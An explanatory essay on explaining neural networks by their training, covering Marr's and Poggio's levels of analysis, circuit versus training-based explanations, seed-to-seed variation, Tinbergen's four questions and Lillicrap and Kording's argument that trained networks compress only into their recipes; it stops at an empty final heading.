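# Explaining neural networks by how they were trained: objectives, learning rules and architectures

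## Marr's levels, circuits and training recipes

Explaining a neural network by its training means using the process that produced it to account for what it does or how it works inside. The usual alternative is to examine the trained network and work out which parts do what. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use both approaches, and they disagree about how much each can explain.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products, and passes the result through a simple curve to the next layer of units. At the start the weights are random and the network does nothing useful. Training changes them. A programmer chooses an objective (also called the loss), which is typically a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A computer then works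 out the gradient: how much the objective would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and does so again, often millions of times:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the objective

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Nobody picks the final weights by hand, and a large language model has billions of them, so people can build a network without being able to explain how it works.

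### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with brains. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example.

The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these expectations define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine does the computation. A register might use Arabic numerals, add the last digits first and carry. The hardware level covers what physically carries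 out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". A cash register that adds could store numbers in different ways, and its wiring diagram does not explain why a shop wants addition. Some phenomena can also be explained mainly at one level. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb comes from the physical machinery of the eye. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions, needs to mention the two solid shapes the drawing could depict. Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), listed four "nearly independent" levels rather than three.

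The designers of a neural network write down an objective and collect examples, and training produces the algorithm, whereas the designers of a cash register know what it has to compute and choose the algorithm themselves. The literature gives several answers to where training belongs in Marr's scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level and the network's circuits at the hardware level, though it acknowledges that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and hardware. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) likens the theory of training to physics and matches it roughly with Marr's bottom level, placing mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms, in the middle. *The Levels of Understanding framework,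 revised* (Poggio, 2012) adds learning and evolution as further levels on top.

In the fourth and cleanest answer, from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), training is a second thing to explain, separate from the network it produces. Davies and Khakzar apply Marr's levels (what is computed, how, and in what hardware) to each. For a network that learns from rewards, "its algorithm" can mean the procedure that adjusted the weights or the steps the trained network follows to pick an action. They call an analysis of the learning procedure "orthogonal" to the question of what the network represents and computes.

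### Two explanations of an edge detector

Suppose a network sorts photographs by what they show, and one unit in its first layer responds strongly wherever a light area meets a dark one. Why does this network detect edges?

One answer describes what the unit computes. Suppose it receives six pixels, in two columns of three, with a weight of +1 on each left-hand pixel and −1 on each right-hand pixel. On a patch of even brightness 5, the unit computes 15 − 15 = 0. On a patch with brightness 9 on the left and 1 on the right, it computes 27 − 3 = 24. The unit therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left, and later layers can combine it with other units to detect corners and outlines. This is a circuit explanation, which explains a network's behaviour by the parts of the trained network and how they interact. Researchers can test it by setting the unit's output to zero, or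 replacing it with the unit's output for a different image (activation patching), and checking whether the network's answer changes as the explanation predicts.

The other answer describes how the unit came about. The objective favoured weights that sorted photographs correctly, and outlines help to tell the objects in photographs apart. The architecture gave each first-layer unit a small patch of the image, and gradient descent arrived at weights that respond to edges. This is a genetic explanation, in the sense of "genesis". Researchers can test it by training the network again with something changed, for instance on photographs without sharp edges, and counting the edge detectors.

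Both answers can be true. The circuit explanation would hold even if an engineer had set the weights by hand, and someone could give the genetic explanation without looking at the weights. Simon and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in networks, and that much work remains on why those mechanisms form. They hope a theory of training can play the role that evolution plays in biology.

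Genetic explanations, like evolutionary ones, are easy to invent after the fact. Someone who has found edge detectors can say that edges were useful, but they could have explained blob detectors just as easily. A genetic explanation is useful when it makes a prediction before anyone looks inside the network, or when a new training run could prove it wrong.

### Training as a function

Experiments of this sort are unusually feasible for neural networks, because nothing that goes into training is hidden. Everything fits into one line:

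weights = Train(architecture, objective, learning rule, data, seed)

The architecture is the arrangement of the units and the operations they can perform. The objective is the number that training lowers or, in some setups, raises. The learning rule is the procedure that updates the weights, such as gradient descent, together with its settings and the distribution of starting weights. Architecture, objective, learning rule and data make up the training recipe. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of starting weights and example order.

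With all five arguments in place, the function returns one network (small hardware effects aside). Without the seed, we have to explain a population of networks that the recipe could have produced, which may or may not be alike in the respect we care about. Philosophers would call this underdetermination. It also occurs in the other direction, because one network may fit several recipes. The recipe's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well, narrows the population.

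Counterfactual retraining can now be defined. Let P be any property that one can measure in a trained network, such as its accuracy or its number of edge detectors. The effect of changing the data, say, is

effect = average over seeds of P(network trained on the new data) − average over seeds of P(network trained on the old data)

with architecture, objective and learning rule held fixed. The same definition works for a change in any other part of the recipe.

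*MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, points out that when training is random, such methods predict how a new model would behave on average. They do not show how a particular model would have turned out had its data been different. Since retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers often estimate its result instead, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes the estimate from the quantity it is meant to estimate.

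### Why one run per recipe proves little

Suppose a researcher suspects that blurring the training photographs reduces the number of edge detectors among a network's 64 first-layer units. She trains five networks on sharp photographs and five on blurred ones, each with its own random seed, and counts the edge detectors in each network's first layer.

| Invented data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
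|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs | 22 | 31 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Blurred photographs | 24 | 15 | 29 | 19 | 23 | 22 |

If she had trained only one network of each kind, she might have got 31 edge detectors in the sharp run and 15 in the blurred run, and concluded that blurring halves the number. She might equally have got 18 and 29, and concluded that blurring raises it by more than half. Of the 25 ways to pair one sharp run with one blurred run, 16 make blurring seem to lower the count and 9 make it seem to raise it.

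Even five runs of each kind are too few to show that the difference is real. The means differ by 3, but the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error that chance alone would produce) is about 3.3. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so if the true difference is 3, she would need roughly 24 networks of each kind for it to be twice its standard error. Yet *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives five as an example of how many runs researchers commonly use to average out training noise.

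Real networks can vary much more than these invented ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on sentences designed to expose networks that only check for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Depending on the run, a researcher who trained only one network could have concluded that the recipe teaches nothing about subjects and objects or that it teaches a fair amount.

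The problem persists in more recent models. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, then repeated a run with other seeds. Changing the seed moved accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, more than any change of data or recipe they had tried, and they had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. Other properties barely changed. The reasoning stayed in Greek under all three seeds, and its length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

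An average over training runs can mislead when the results fall into clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a small language model, reset its top layers at random 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they failed to answer in the required format. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher, so a mean over all the runs would describe hardly any of them. Adding questions raised the chance that a run ended up in the better group. Resetting the top layers takes less compute than training from scratch, but it may not reproduce all the variation that fresh runs would show. Mlodozeniec,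 Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, find that some training examples drastically change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily moving the mean. Reporting the whole distribution is therefore safer than reporting only the mean.

Training can still be consistent across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports highly consistent training dynamics with a few outlier runs. Consistency seems to improve with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds disagree in their next-word predictions. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. The number of seeds needed depends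 on the property being studied and on the network, and the only way to find out is to train a few and see how much the results vary.

### Three kinds of prediction

"Training explains the network" can mean at least three different things, and each of the cases that follow has to answer for all three.

A genetic explanation might predict that a property will appear, for example that a network trained on photographs with a particular recipe will have edge detectors in its first layer. When training runs fall into clusters, as they did for Zhao and colleagues, the prediction should be given as a probability.

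A training recipe might also determine the form a property takes. Edge detectors, for example, can be broad or narrow, and one unit or several together can detect an edge. More generally, two networks can produce the same outputs using different algorithms. A recipe can guarantee that a network solves a problem without determining which solution it uses, and then someone has to examine the network to find out.

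Finally, an explanation based on training might predict how the network behaves on new inputs, such as pencil drawings for a network trained only on photographs. This is often what people most want to know, and finding it out does not always require examining the network's internals. Ku and colleagues describe a study of language models that started from the models' main training objective, predicting the next piece of text. The researchers reasoned that such models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness should not matter. They tested this on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

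The same kind of reasoning would have explained little about the differences among the 100 copies of BERT. The pull towards common text comes from an objective that every run shares, so it may be possible to derive it without knowing the seed. But how a copy of BERT handled a swapped subject and object depended on which of many solutions that run had reached, and McCoy and colleagues think it likely that training did not favour any of those solutions over the others.

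## Poggio's proposal to add learning and evolution to Marr's levels

Marr's three levels apply to a machine that already works, and they leave out how it came to work that way. Tomaso Poggio, the MIT neuroscientist who developed the levels with Marr, called this a "surprising omission" in 2012 and added two more levels, learning and evolution. If he is right, an account of a network's training is a level of explanation alongside an account of its algorithm, and may even matter more. Poggio included two good objections from colleagues at the end of his paper.

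### From fly vision to five levels

The levels came out of research on flies that Werner Reichardt and his colleagues began in the late 1950s, according to *A look into the cockpit of the fly* (Egelhaaf and Borst, 1993). They measured what a fly saw and how it steered, and worked out formal algorithms that connected the two. Reichardt and Poggio studied fly vision in *Visual control of orientation behaviour in the fly* (1976) because it is complex enough to be interesting but simple enough to measure. They distinguished three levels: the behaviour of the whole animal, the algorithms, and the cells and circuits.

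In the spring of 1976 Poggio discussed these levels at length with Marr, who insisted on replacing the level of behaviour with one of computation. A description of behaviour might be that a fly turns towards a dark stripe. A description of the computation also includes what the fly has to work out to turn, such as the direction of the stripe, and why. Poggio thinks Marr was right about this, but regrets the loss of an argument he had made with Reichardt, that researchers must study all the levels at once because a finding about behaviour suggests which experiments to do on cells. Marr's book instead stressed how independent the levels are.

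The joint paper did describe some dependence between the levels. According to Marr and Poggio, the problem determines the nature of the computation, the hardware determines which mechanisms are available, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. This is enough to explain a cash register, but not the 100 copies of BERT, which had the same problem and architecture yet handled swapped subjects and objects very differently. Those differences arose during training.

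Poggio's revised list runs from top to bottom:

1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

Poggio added learning partly for a practical reason. Someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognise objects can build a machine that recognises them, without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. The same reasoning applies to evolution, since someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand how they learn. Poggio also suggested, more cautiously, that a description of the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions might be "deeper and more useful" than a description of what the system learns.

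The practical reason shows that knowledge of learning is powerful, but people can make a thing without being able to explain it. Dog breeders, for example, produced pointers and retrievers for centuries without knowing anything about dogs' brains. Poggio's answer is partly that scientists' standards of understanding change. Biologists were once satisfied when they had found the gene responsible for a disease, and now they want the network of chemical reactions around it. In 2012 some researchers already regarded knowing how to learn a task as an adequate explanation of it. But Poggio himself wrote that a full understanding requires every level, and that a theory of vision should make predictions at each of them.

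### One object, a hundred million views

Poggio uses people's ability to recognise an object from any angle as an example of what a theory of learning can explain. He starts by counting how many distinguishable images one object can produce in a patch of the visual field 10 degrees wide, assuming the eye can resolve a few minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree).

| What changes | Distinguishable images |
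|---|---|
| Position | more than 1,000 |
| Rotation in depth, as when a face turns to show its profile | more than 1,000 |
| Rotation in the image plane, as when a head tilts | more than 10 |
| Size | more than 10 |
| All four combined | at least 100,000,000 |

Even the modest figure for position comes to 14,400, with 120 positions across and 120 down in steps of five minutes of arc. Poggio doubts that people can distinguish more than 100 to 1,000 types of dog, so most of the variety in images comes from the viewpoint. A system that could discount the viewpoint would have a much easier job.

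A system could tell one person's face from other people's by comparing each new image with stored examples and choosing the closest. Poggio estimates that it would need about 10^8 examples, one for every view, if it compared raw images, but only one example if it first converted each image into a "signature" that stays the same whatever the view.

In Poggio's theory, the visual system learns to compute such signatures during development by watching things move. When one image smoothly turns into another, both probably show the same object, so no one has to supply labels. A toy example shows how stored views of one object can help with a different object. Each image has four pixels in a ring, so whatever slides off one end reappears at the other. The system has watched the pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) slide round the ring and stored it in all four positions. When a new image arrives, the system multiplies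 it pixel by pixel with each stored pattern, adds up the products for each, and keeps the largest of the four totals.

- For the image (3, 1, 0, 0) the totals are 7, 2, 0 and 3, so the signature is 7.
- For the same image moved two places, (0, 0, 3, 1), the totals are 0, 3, 7 and 2, so the signature is still 7.
- For a different image, (1, 3, 0, 0), the totals are 5, 6, 0 and 1, so the signature is 6, and it stays 6 wherever the image moves.

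One example of each image is now enough to tell the images apart in every position. A real system would need many stored patterns, since a single number cannot separate many images.

Poggio presents the fall from 10^8 examples to one as a conjecture. It assumes that different people's faces differ by more than the noise in the data. The mathematical result he cites is narrower than the estimate, because it covers only affine transformations of a flat image, which shift, rotate, scale or stretch it. Position, tilt and size account for a factor of about 10^5 in his count. Rotation in depth accounts for the other 10^3, but it is not in general an affine transformation, because turning a head can bring a hidden ear into view. Using only the proved result, the number of examples would fall to about 1,000.

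Still, this genetic explanation makes a prediction that could in principle be checked. If the theory is right, how neurons in the visual system respond depends on the transformations the animal saw while it was developing, so an animal raised where objects moved differently should end up with neurons that respond differently. The argument also depends on Marr's computational level, because it starts from a goal, discounting the viewpoint, and then turns to the kind of learning that would achieve it.

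### What Poggio has said about deep networks

In the same 2012 paper, Poggio misjudged deep networks, those with many layers, as "likely to be just a distraction". He quoted Marr's 1975 remark that a neural network theory is of no value unless it is closely tied to the anatomy of some part of the brain and makes unexpected predictions. Later that year a deep network won ImageNet, a major image recognition contest, by a wide margin. The network clearly illustrated Poggio's own point that one can build a machine that recognises objects without knowing the algorithm it uses.

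Poggio publicly changed his mind in *What if* (2015), where he went through his old reasons for scepticism and offered possible answers. He had thought it implausible that a child could learn from millions of labelled pictures, as these networks did. But a baby who moves its eyes once a second, eight hours a day, for 360 days gets about 10 million images. If continuity of motion or some other clue shows which images belong together for only a tenth of them, that still leaves about a million. He was most surprised that gradient descent worked at all with so many weights and comparatively little data. He still could not explain why networks needed many layers.

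In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), Poggio said that he had been sceptical of deep networks and had been wrong. Until about 2008, shallow networks had worked as well as deep ones. He had also avoided backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient in a network with many layers, because he did not believe brains could do it. He thinks he was right about brains but should have used backpropagation in machines anyway.

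He now answers the question about layers with what he calls sparse compositionality. The number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary function may grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable needs ten values, a function of eight variables needs 10^8 parameters, and a function of the 1,000 pixels in a small image needs 10^1000. But suppose the eight-variable function is built like a knockout tournament: four small functions each combine two of the variables, two more combine those results in pairs, and a final one combines the last two results. These seven functions have two inputs each, so on the same crude count they need 7 × 10^2 = 700 parameters. A network with several layers can copy this structure.

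Poggio argues that every function a computer can compute in a reasonable time has such a structure, because any program breaks down into simple operations with few inputs. However, this doesn't explain how training finds the structure. Good ciphers, for example, are quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to learn from examples. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) propose a second principle, genericity, which holds that the functions people want networks to learn contain simple signals that gradient descent can follow. They describe this principle as more conjectural than the first.

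Poggio remarks in passing that a function usually has many such decompositions, which matters more to anyone who wants to know what is inside a particular network. The theory might therefore explain why deep networks can learn to recognise faces without identifying which small functions a given network has learned. Poggio and Gabrieli also write that modern AI works but "we don't know why". That is hard to reconcile with the view that knowing how to train a system already explains it adequately.

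### Nishihara's and Leibo's objections

Keith Nishihara, one of the two colleagues whose comments Poggio printed, asked whether there is a computational theory of learning, whether there are algorithms for learning, and whether the brain has mechanisms for learning. He thought the answer to all three was yes. In that case learning is not a level above computation. It is a separate process that has all of Marr's levels itself, and Nishihara drew it in its own column:

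| Marr's level | Vision | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | Theory of stereo vision or shape recognition | Mathematics of learning |
| Algorithm | A way of matching the images from the two eyes | A particular learning algorithm |
| Mechanism | Filtering and correlation in the cortex | Learning mechanisms in the cortex |

The photograph-sorting network fits this scheme well. It computes a label for each photograph, its algorithm uses edges and outlines, and its hardware is a chip. Its training computes a set of weights with a low loss, the training algorithm is gradient descent, and the hardware may be a different set of chips. Davies and Khakzar's later proposal to apply Marr's levels twice has the same structure.

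Nishihara's learning column is also useful in practice. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) analyses learning at the computational level, asking what feedback a learner gets and setting aside units and connections. In a language model, the next word of a text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. He argues that this kind of learning from corrections underlies language models, image generators and game-playing programs. Because the claim concerns the form of the learning problem, it could hold for people even if their brains are nothing like these networks. On Poggio's list, this would be an analysis at the computational level of the learning level, which suggests that the list mixes levels of analysis with a subject that can be analysed at those levels.

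Joel Leibo, the other colleague, objected to the word "level". He did not see how anyone could give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning or evolution. One can completely describe a cash register as a device that adds, leaving out how it adds, or as a set of gears. Both describe the machine at one time, whereas an account of learning describes earlier events.

Suppose someone trains a network, and someone else copies its weights by hand into an identical computer. The two networks compute the same thing with the same algorithm on the same hardware, so they match at all of Marr's levels, even though only one of them has learned. If learning were a level in Marr's sense, the two machines would have to differ at that level, yet no test of the machines could reveal the difference.

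A training recipe and its random seed together determine every weight, so in that sense the explanation is complete. But to find out what the network does, one still has to run the training and examine the trained network.

Leibo also asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm. If it is, learning and evolution are two answers to the same question, not separate levels. Asked a similar question in the 2026 interview, Poggio said that learning searches within a set of possible solutions, while evolution may change the set, for instance by producing a new architecture. He had made the same division in 2015, when he suggested that genes determine the architecture of the visual system and experience sets the weights. On this view, evolution only has to find machinery that can learn the task, not the full solution.

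This difference is real, and it also holds for artificial networks, where engineers try out architectures and training sets the weights. But it doesn't make learning or evolution a level. The difference is between an outer search for a good recipe, by evolution or an engineer, and an inner search in which each recipe produces networks.

Poggio wrote that his friends had "logically compelling arguments" against adding levels, that their alternatives might be logically better, and that he mainly wanted to capture what scientists now mean by understanding intelligence. Poggio (2021), in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, goes further and doubts that the levels framework strictly applies to the brain, because the levels depend on each other too much. This interdependence is a fair reason to study the levels together, as he and Reichardt did with the fly, but it does not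 answer Leibo's objection that an account of learning does not describe the finished system.

### How a trait works and how it came about

Biologists had drawn a similar distinction well before Poggio's revision. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. The shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had passed over that day. Mayr called these proximate causes. The species had also evolved a disposition to migrate, because warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. He called these ultimate causes. The two kinds of cause are compatible, because proximate causes explain why the bird left that night and ultimate causes explain why its species migrates at all.

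Mayr's division doesn't quite fit learning, because he counted an individual's development among the proximate causes. Two years later Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, drew finer lines. As Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) recount, he took over three questions from the biologist Julian Huxley, about a behaviour's causation, its survival value and its evolution, and added a fourth about its ontogeny, meaning how it develops in the individual. All of Poggio's levels fit somewhere among the four questions:

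| Tinbergen's question | Asked about an edge detector in a network | Poggio's level |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Which weights make the unit respond to edges? | Algorithms, hardware |
| Ontogeny | How did training produce those weights? | Learning and development |
| Survival value | What good does detecting edges do? | Computation, in so far as it covers why |
| Evolution | How did engineers arrive at this recipe? | Evolution |

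The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues have tried using Tinbergen's questions to study machines. Rahwan wondered why only computer scientists were studying the behaviour of AI systems, and he assembled 22 colleagues from fields such as economics, anthropology and biology to propose a new science (Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argue that the people who build AI systems mostly check whether the systems perform their intended task, and that finding out what else the systems do takes the experiments and statistics of behavioural science.

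They also caution against relying on the recipe alone, because the code that specifies an architecture and trains a model can be simple while the resulting model is so complex that even its makers struggle to interpret it. The shortcut that Poggio described therefore has a drawback, since having the source code may not be enough to predict what the system will do.

The analogy with animals needs some care. *Concept 1*, a page from Rahwan's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, relates a machine's function to whatever makes machines of that type more or less common, which need not be the training objective. An edge detector may lower the loss during training, while companies adopt the network because it is cheap to run. Training changes a single individual, as development does, but it keeps changes because they improve a score, which is closer to natural selection. Unlike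 mutation, gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight before moving it.

Biologists disagree about how far to rely on Tinbergen's four questions. Taborsky (2014) argues that the questions have been influential for so long partly because people misunderstood his article. But the argument here depends only on the distinction between a circuit explanation and a genetic one. Learning is therefore better understood as a second thing to explain, with its own computational, algorithmic and hardware levels, than as a further level of the trained network.

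Learning and computing are harder to separate in brains than in artificial networks. A finished artificial network usually keeps its weights fixed while people use it, so learning and computing happen at different times. In a brain, the same synapses do both all the time, so a neuroscientist who ignored learning would also get the present mechanism wrong. Poggio was writing mainly about brains. Tinbergen, too, wanted researchers to give equal attention to each of his questions and to their integration, according to Beer (2020) in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*.

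None of this refutes Poggio's more interesting suggestion, that a description of the learning is deeper than a description of what the system learns. Whether it is deeper depends on how much about the trained system one can derive from the learning, regardless of whether learning is called a "level". For invariance, Poggio's theory makes a specific prediction about neurons that an experiment could show to be false. For sparse compositionality, the theory leaves open which of many decompositions a network uses, so a description of what the network learned contains information that a description of the learning does not.

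## The argument that trained networks can be compressed only into their training recipes

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, go further than Poggio. They claim that the training recipe is currently the best understanding of a network that anyone has, because nobody can describe the trained network briefly. Lillicrap is a machine learning researcher and Kording a neuroscientist, and they wrote the paper partly as advice to people who study brains. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

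1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. The code that builds and trains a network is compact. Fewer than 100 lines are enough for a network that learns to recognise objects.
3. The trained weights contain knowledge about a complicated world, and nobody can squeeze that knowledge into a compact form without making the network worse at its task.
4. So people understand how such a network comes about, but not how it works after training.

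Lillicrap and Kording offer the extension to brains as a conjecture, and they hold the conclusion only "for the moment". They allow that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks briefly, but they would require it to let a programmer write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training a network. They also accept that understanding a trained network may prove impossible, or possible only for superhuman minds.

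### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Nobody has such a list for Go, which Lillicrap and Kording estimate has 100^800, or 10^1600, plausible games, based on 100 plausible moves at each of 800 turns. They also think the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that any short list would leave out rules that would still improve play a great deal.

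The number of possible games is weak evidence, because some enormous games have short solutions. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a million counters in each heap, there are far too many games to list, but the winning rule is just to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the winning move cuts the heap of 3 down to 1. The heavy tail matters more than the number of games, and the evidence for it in Go is that generations of instructional books have failed to capture strong play.

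Attempts to shrink networks provide more direct evidence. In distillation, researchers train a small network to imitate a large one. According to Lillicrap and Kording, nobody could readily get networks that sort the ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 free parameters. That is far fewer than the 60 million or so in the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, but still too many for people to read.

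That floor is only where the attempts stopped, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves point to a possible exception. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) explains why such floors are hard to prove. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and no general procedure can compute this length. Finding a program that works shows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't show that none exists.

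The most convincing support for the third premise is an example about balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. None of this follows from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. Even at one kilobyte per category, that is 30 megabytes of information, and any description detailed enough to rebuild the whole ability would have to include it.

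### Counting the bytes

A hundred lines of training code need data and a seed to produce a network that contains information about balloons, so a fair comparison has to count the data and the seed too.

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Code, data and seed together amount to a program that outputs the weights, so, writing K for this measure,

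K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + a constant

The constant covers whatever we take for granted, such as the programming language. A program could also store the weights directly, so K(weights) is at most the size of the weights file plus a constant.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published both sides of this comparison for its Olmo 3 language models, releasing the code, data and intermediate stages as well as the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first stage of training, and another 150 billion for the two later stages of the smaller base model, which has 7 billion weights.

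| Part | Rough size | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 megabyte | A generous guess |
| Seed | 8 bytes | One 64-bit number |
| Data | 24 terabytes | 6.05 trillion tokens × 4 bytes |
| Trained weights | 14 gigabytes | 7 billion weights × 2 bytes |

The full recipe is about 1,700 times the size of the weights. Even if a good compressor reduced each token to three bits, the data would fill 2.3 terabytes, about 160 times the size of the weights. So it would be more accurate to call the network a compressed version of its recipe than the reverse.

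A narrower claim is still true. Someone who already has the data needs only a megabyte of code and a seed to determine all 14 gigabytes of weights (small hardware effects aside). Lillicrap and Kording would probably accept this version, since they propose to split the description of a brain into compact principles and incompressible data. They also admit that nobody could take in all the training images, even by looking at them one by one. But then the principles, which people can understand, leave out most of what distinguishes one network from another. The same code could train one model on cookery books and another on court judgments, and someone reading the code couldn't tell which model was which.

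How short a description looks depends heavily on what its reader already has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program must be to make a language model do well at mathematical reasoning, translation or following instructions, without counting the model's weights toward the program's length. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough. Those 151 kilobytes are not a full account of how the model translates, because nearly all of the ability is in the gigabytes of weights that the count leaves out. The hundred lines of training code are short for a similar reason.

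### The genome as a training recipe

The genome is the brain's nearest equivalent to training code. Lillicrap and Kording say it holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, and stress that much of it is redundant or doesn't code for proteins. Only about 20,000 genes have effects, and most probably have little to do with the brain. They therefore hope that biologists can describe what the genome sets up, such as the cell types, the large-scale anatomy and the learning rules, even if nobody can describe everything a brain has learned.

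The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

A short rule of growth, such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours", can determine billions of connections at once, and chance events during growth determine others, so the genome's limited size doesn't show that experience supplies the rest. An upper limit of 750 megabytes also doesn't show that the brain's recipe is compact, since the 2012 ImageNet winner takes up only 240 megabytes at four bytes per weight. The useful part of the genome may be far smaller than that limit, but Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody knows how much information the non-coding part carries.

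They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Later in 2019, they and others, led by Blake Richards, developed this approach into a research programme. The advice could be good even if the counting argument is incomplete, since learning rules may be easier to find than the meaning of individual connections.

### Short recipes that take a long time to run

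Go is an awkward example for the claim that trained networks are incompressible, because a program that plays Go perfectly fits on a page. The program tries every legal move, every reply and every reply to that until the game ends, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Perfect play therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but no computer could ever finish the search.

Some trained Go networks also have short recipes, even with the data included. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from the rules of Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its code, the rules and a seed determine its millions of weights. The rules were the only outside information that went into them, so the balloon argument doesn't apply. Yet the weights are no easier to read than those of an image recogniser, and a huge amount of computation separates the recipe from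 an understanding of the player.

The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A string of a billion zeros is shallow, because a tiny program prints it almost as fast as a computer can print anything. The results of a billion coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program has to contain them all and just copies them out. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run.

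Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility is closely related. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* that nobody can learn the outcome of an irreducible process without simulating it. Physicists often find shortcuts, such as a formula that gives a planet's position next year without calculating every day in between. But even simple laws can produce behaviour for which no shortcut exists.

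Training a large model takes a long time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. A single processor would have needed 157 years. The team spent part of that time settling the recipe, running each of the last stages several times with different learning rates and other settings to see which worked best.

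The amount of computation that training takes doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. For some very simple networks, theorists can already calculate the course of training with a formula, and the field that Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics aims to extend such results. But nobody has a formula that yields the trained weights of a full-sized language model, so even when the recipe is short and complete, we still have to run the training to find them.

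### Whether understanding is compression

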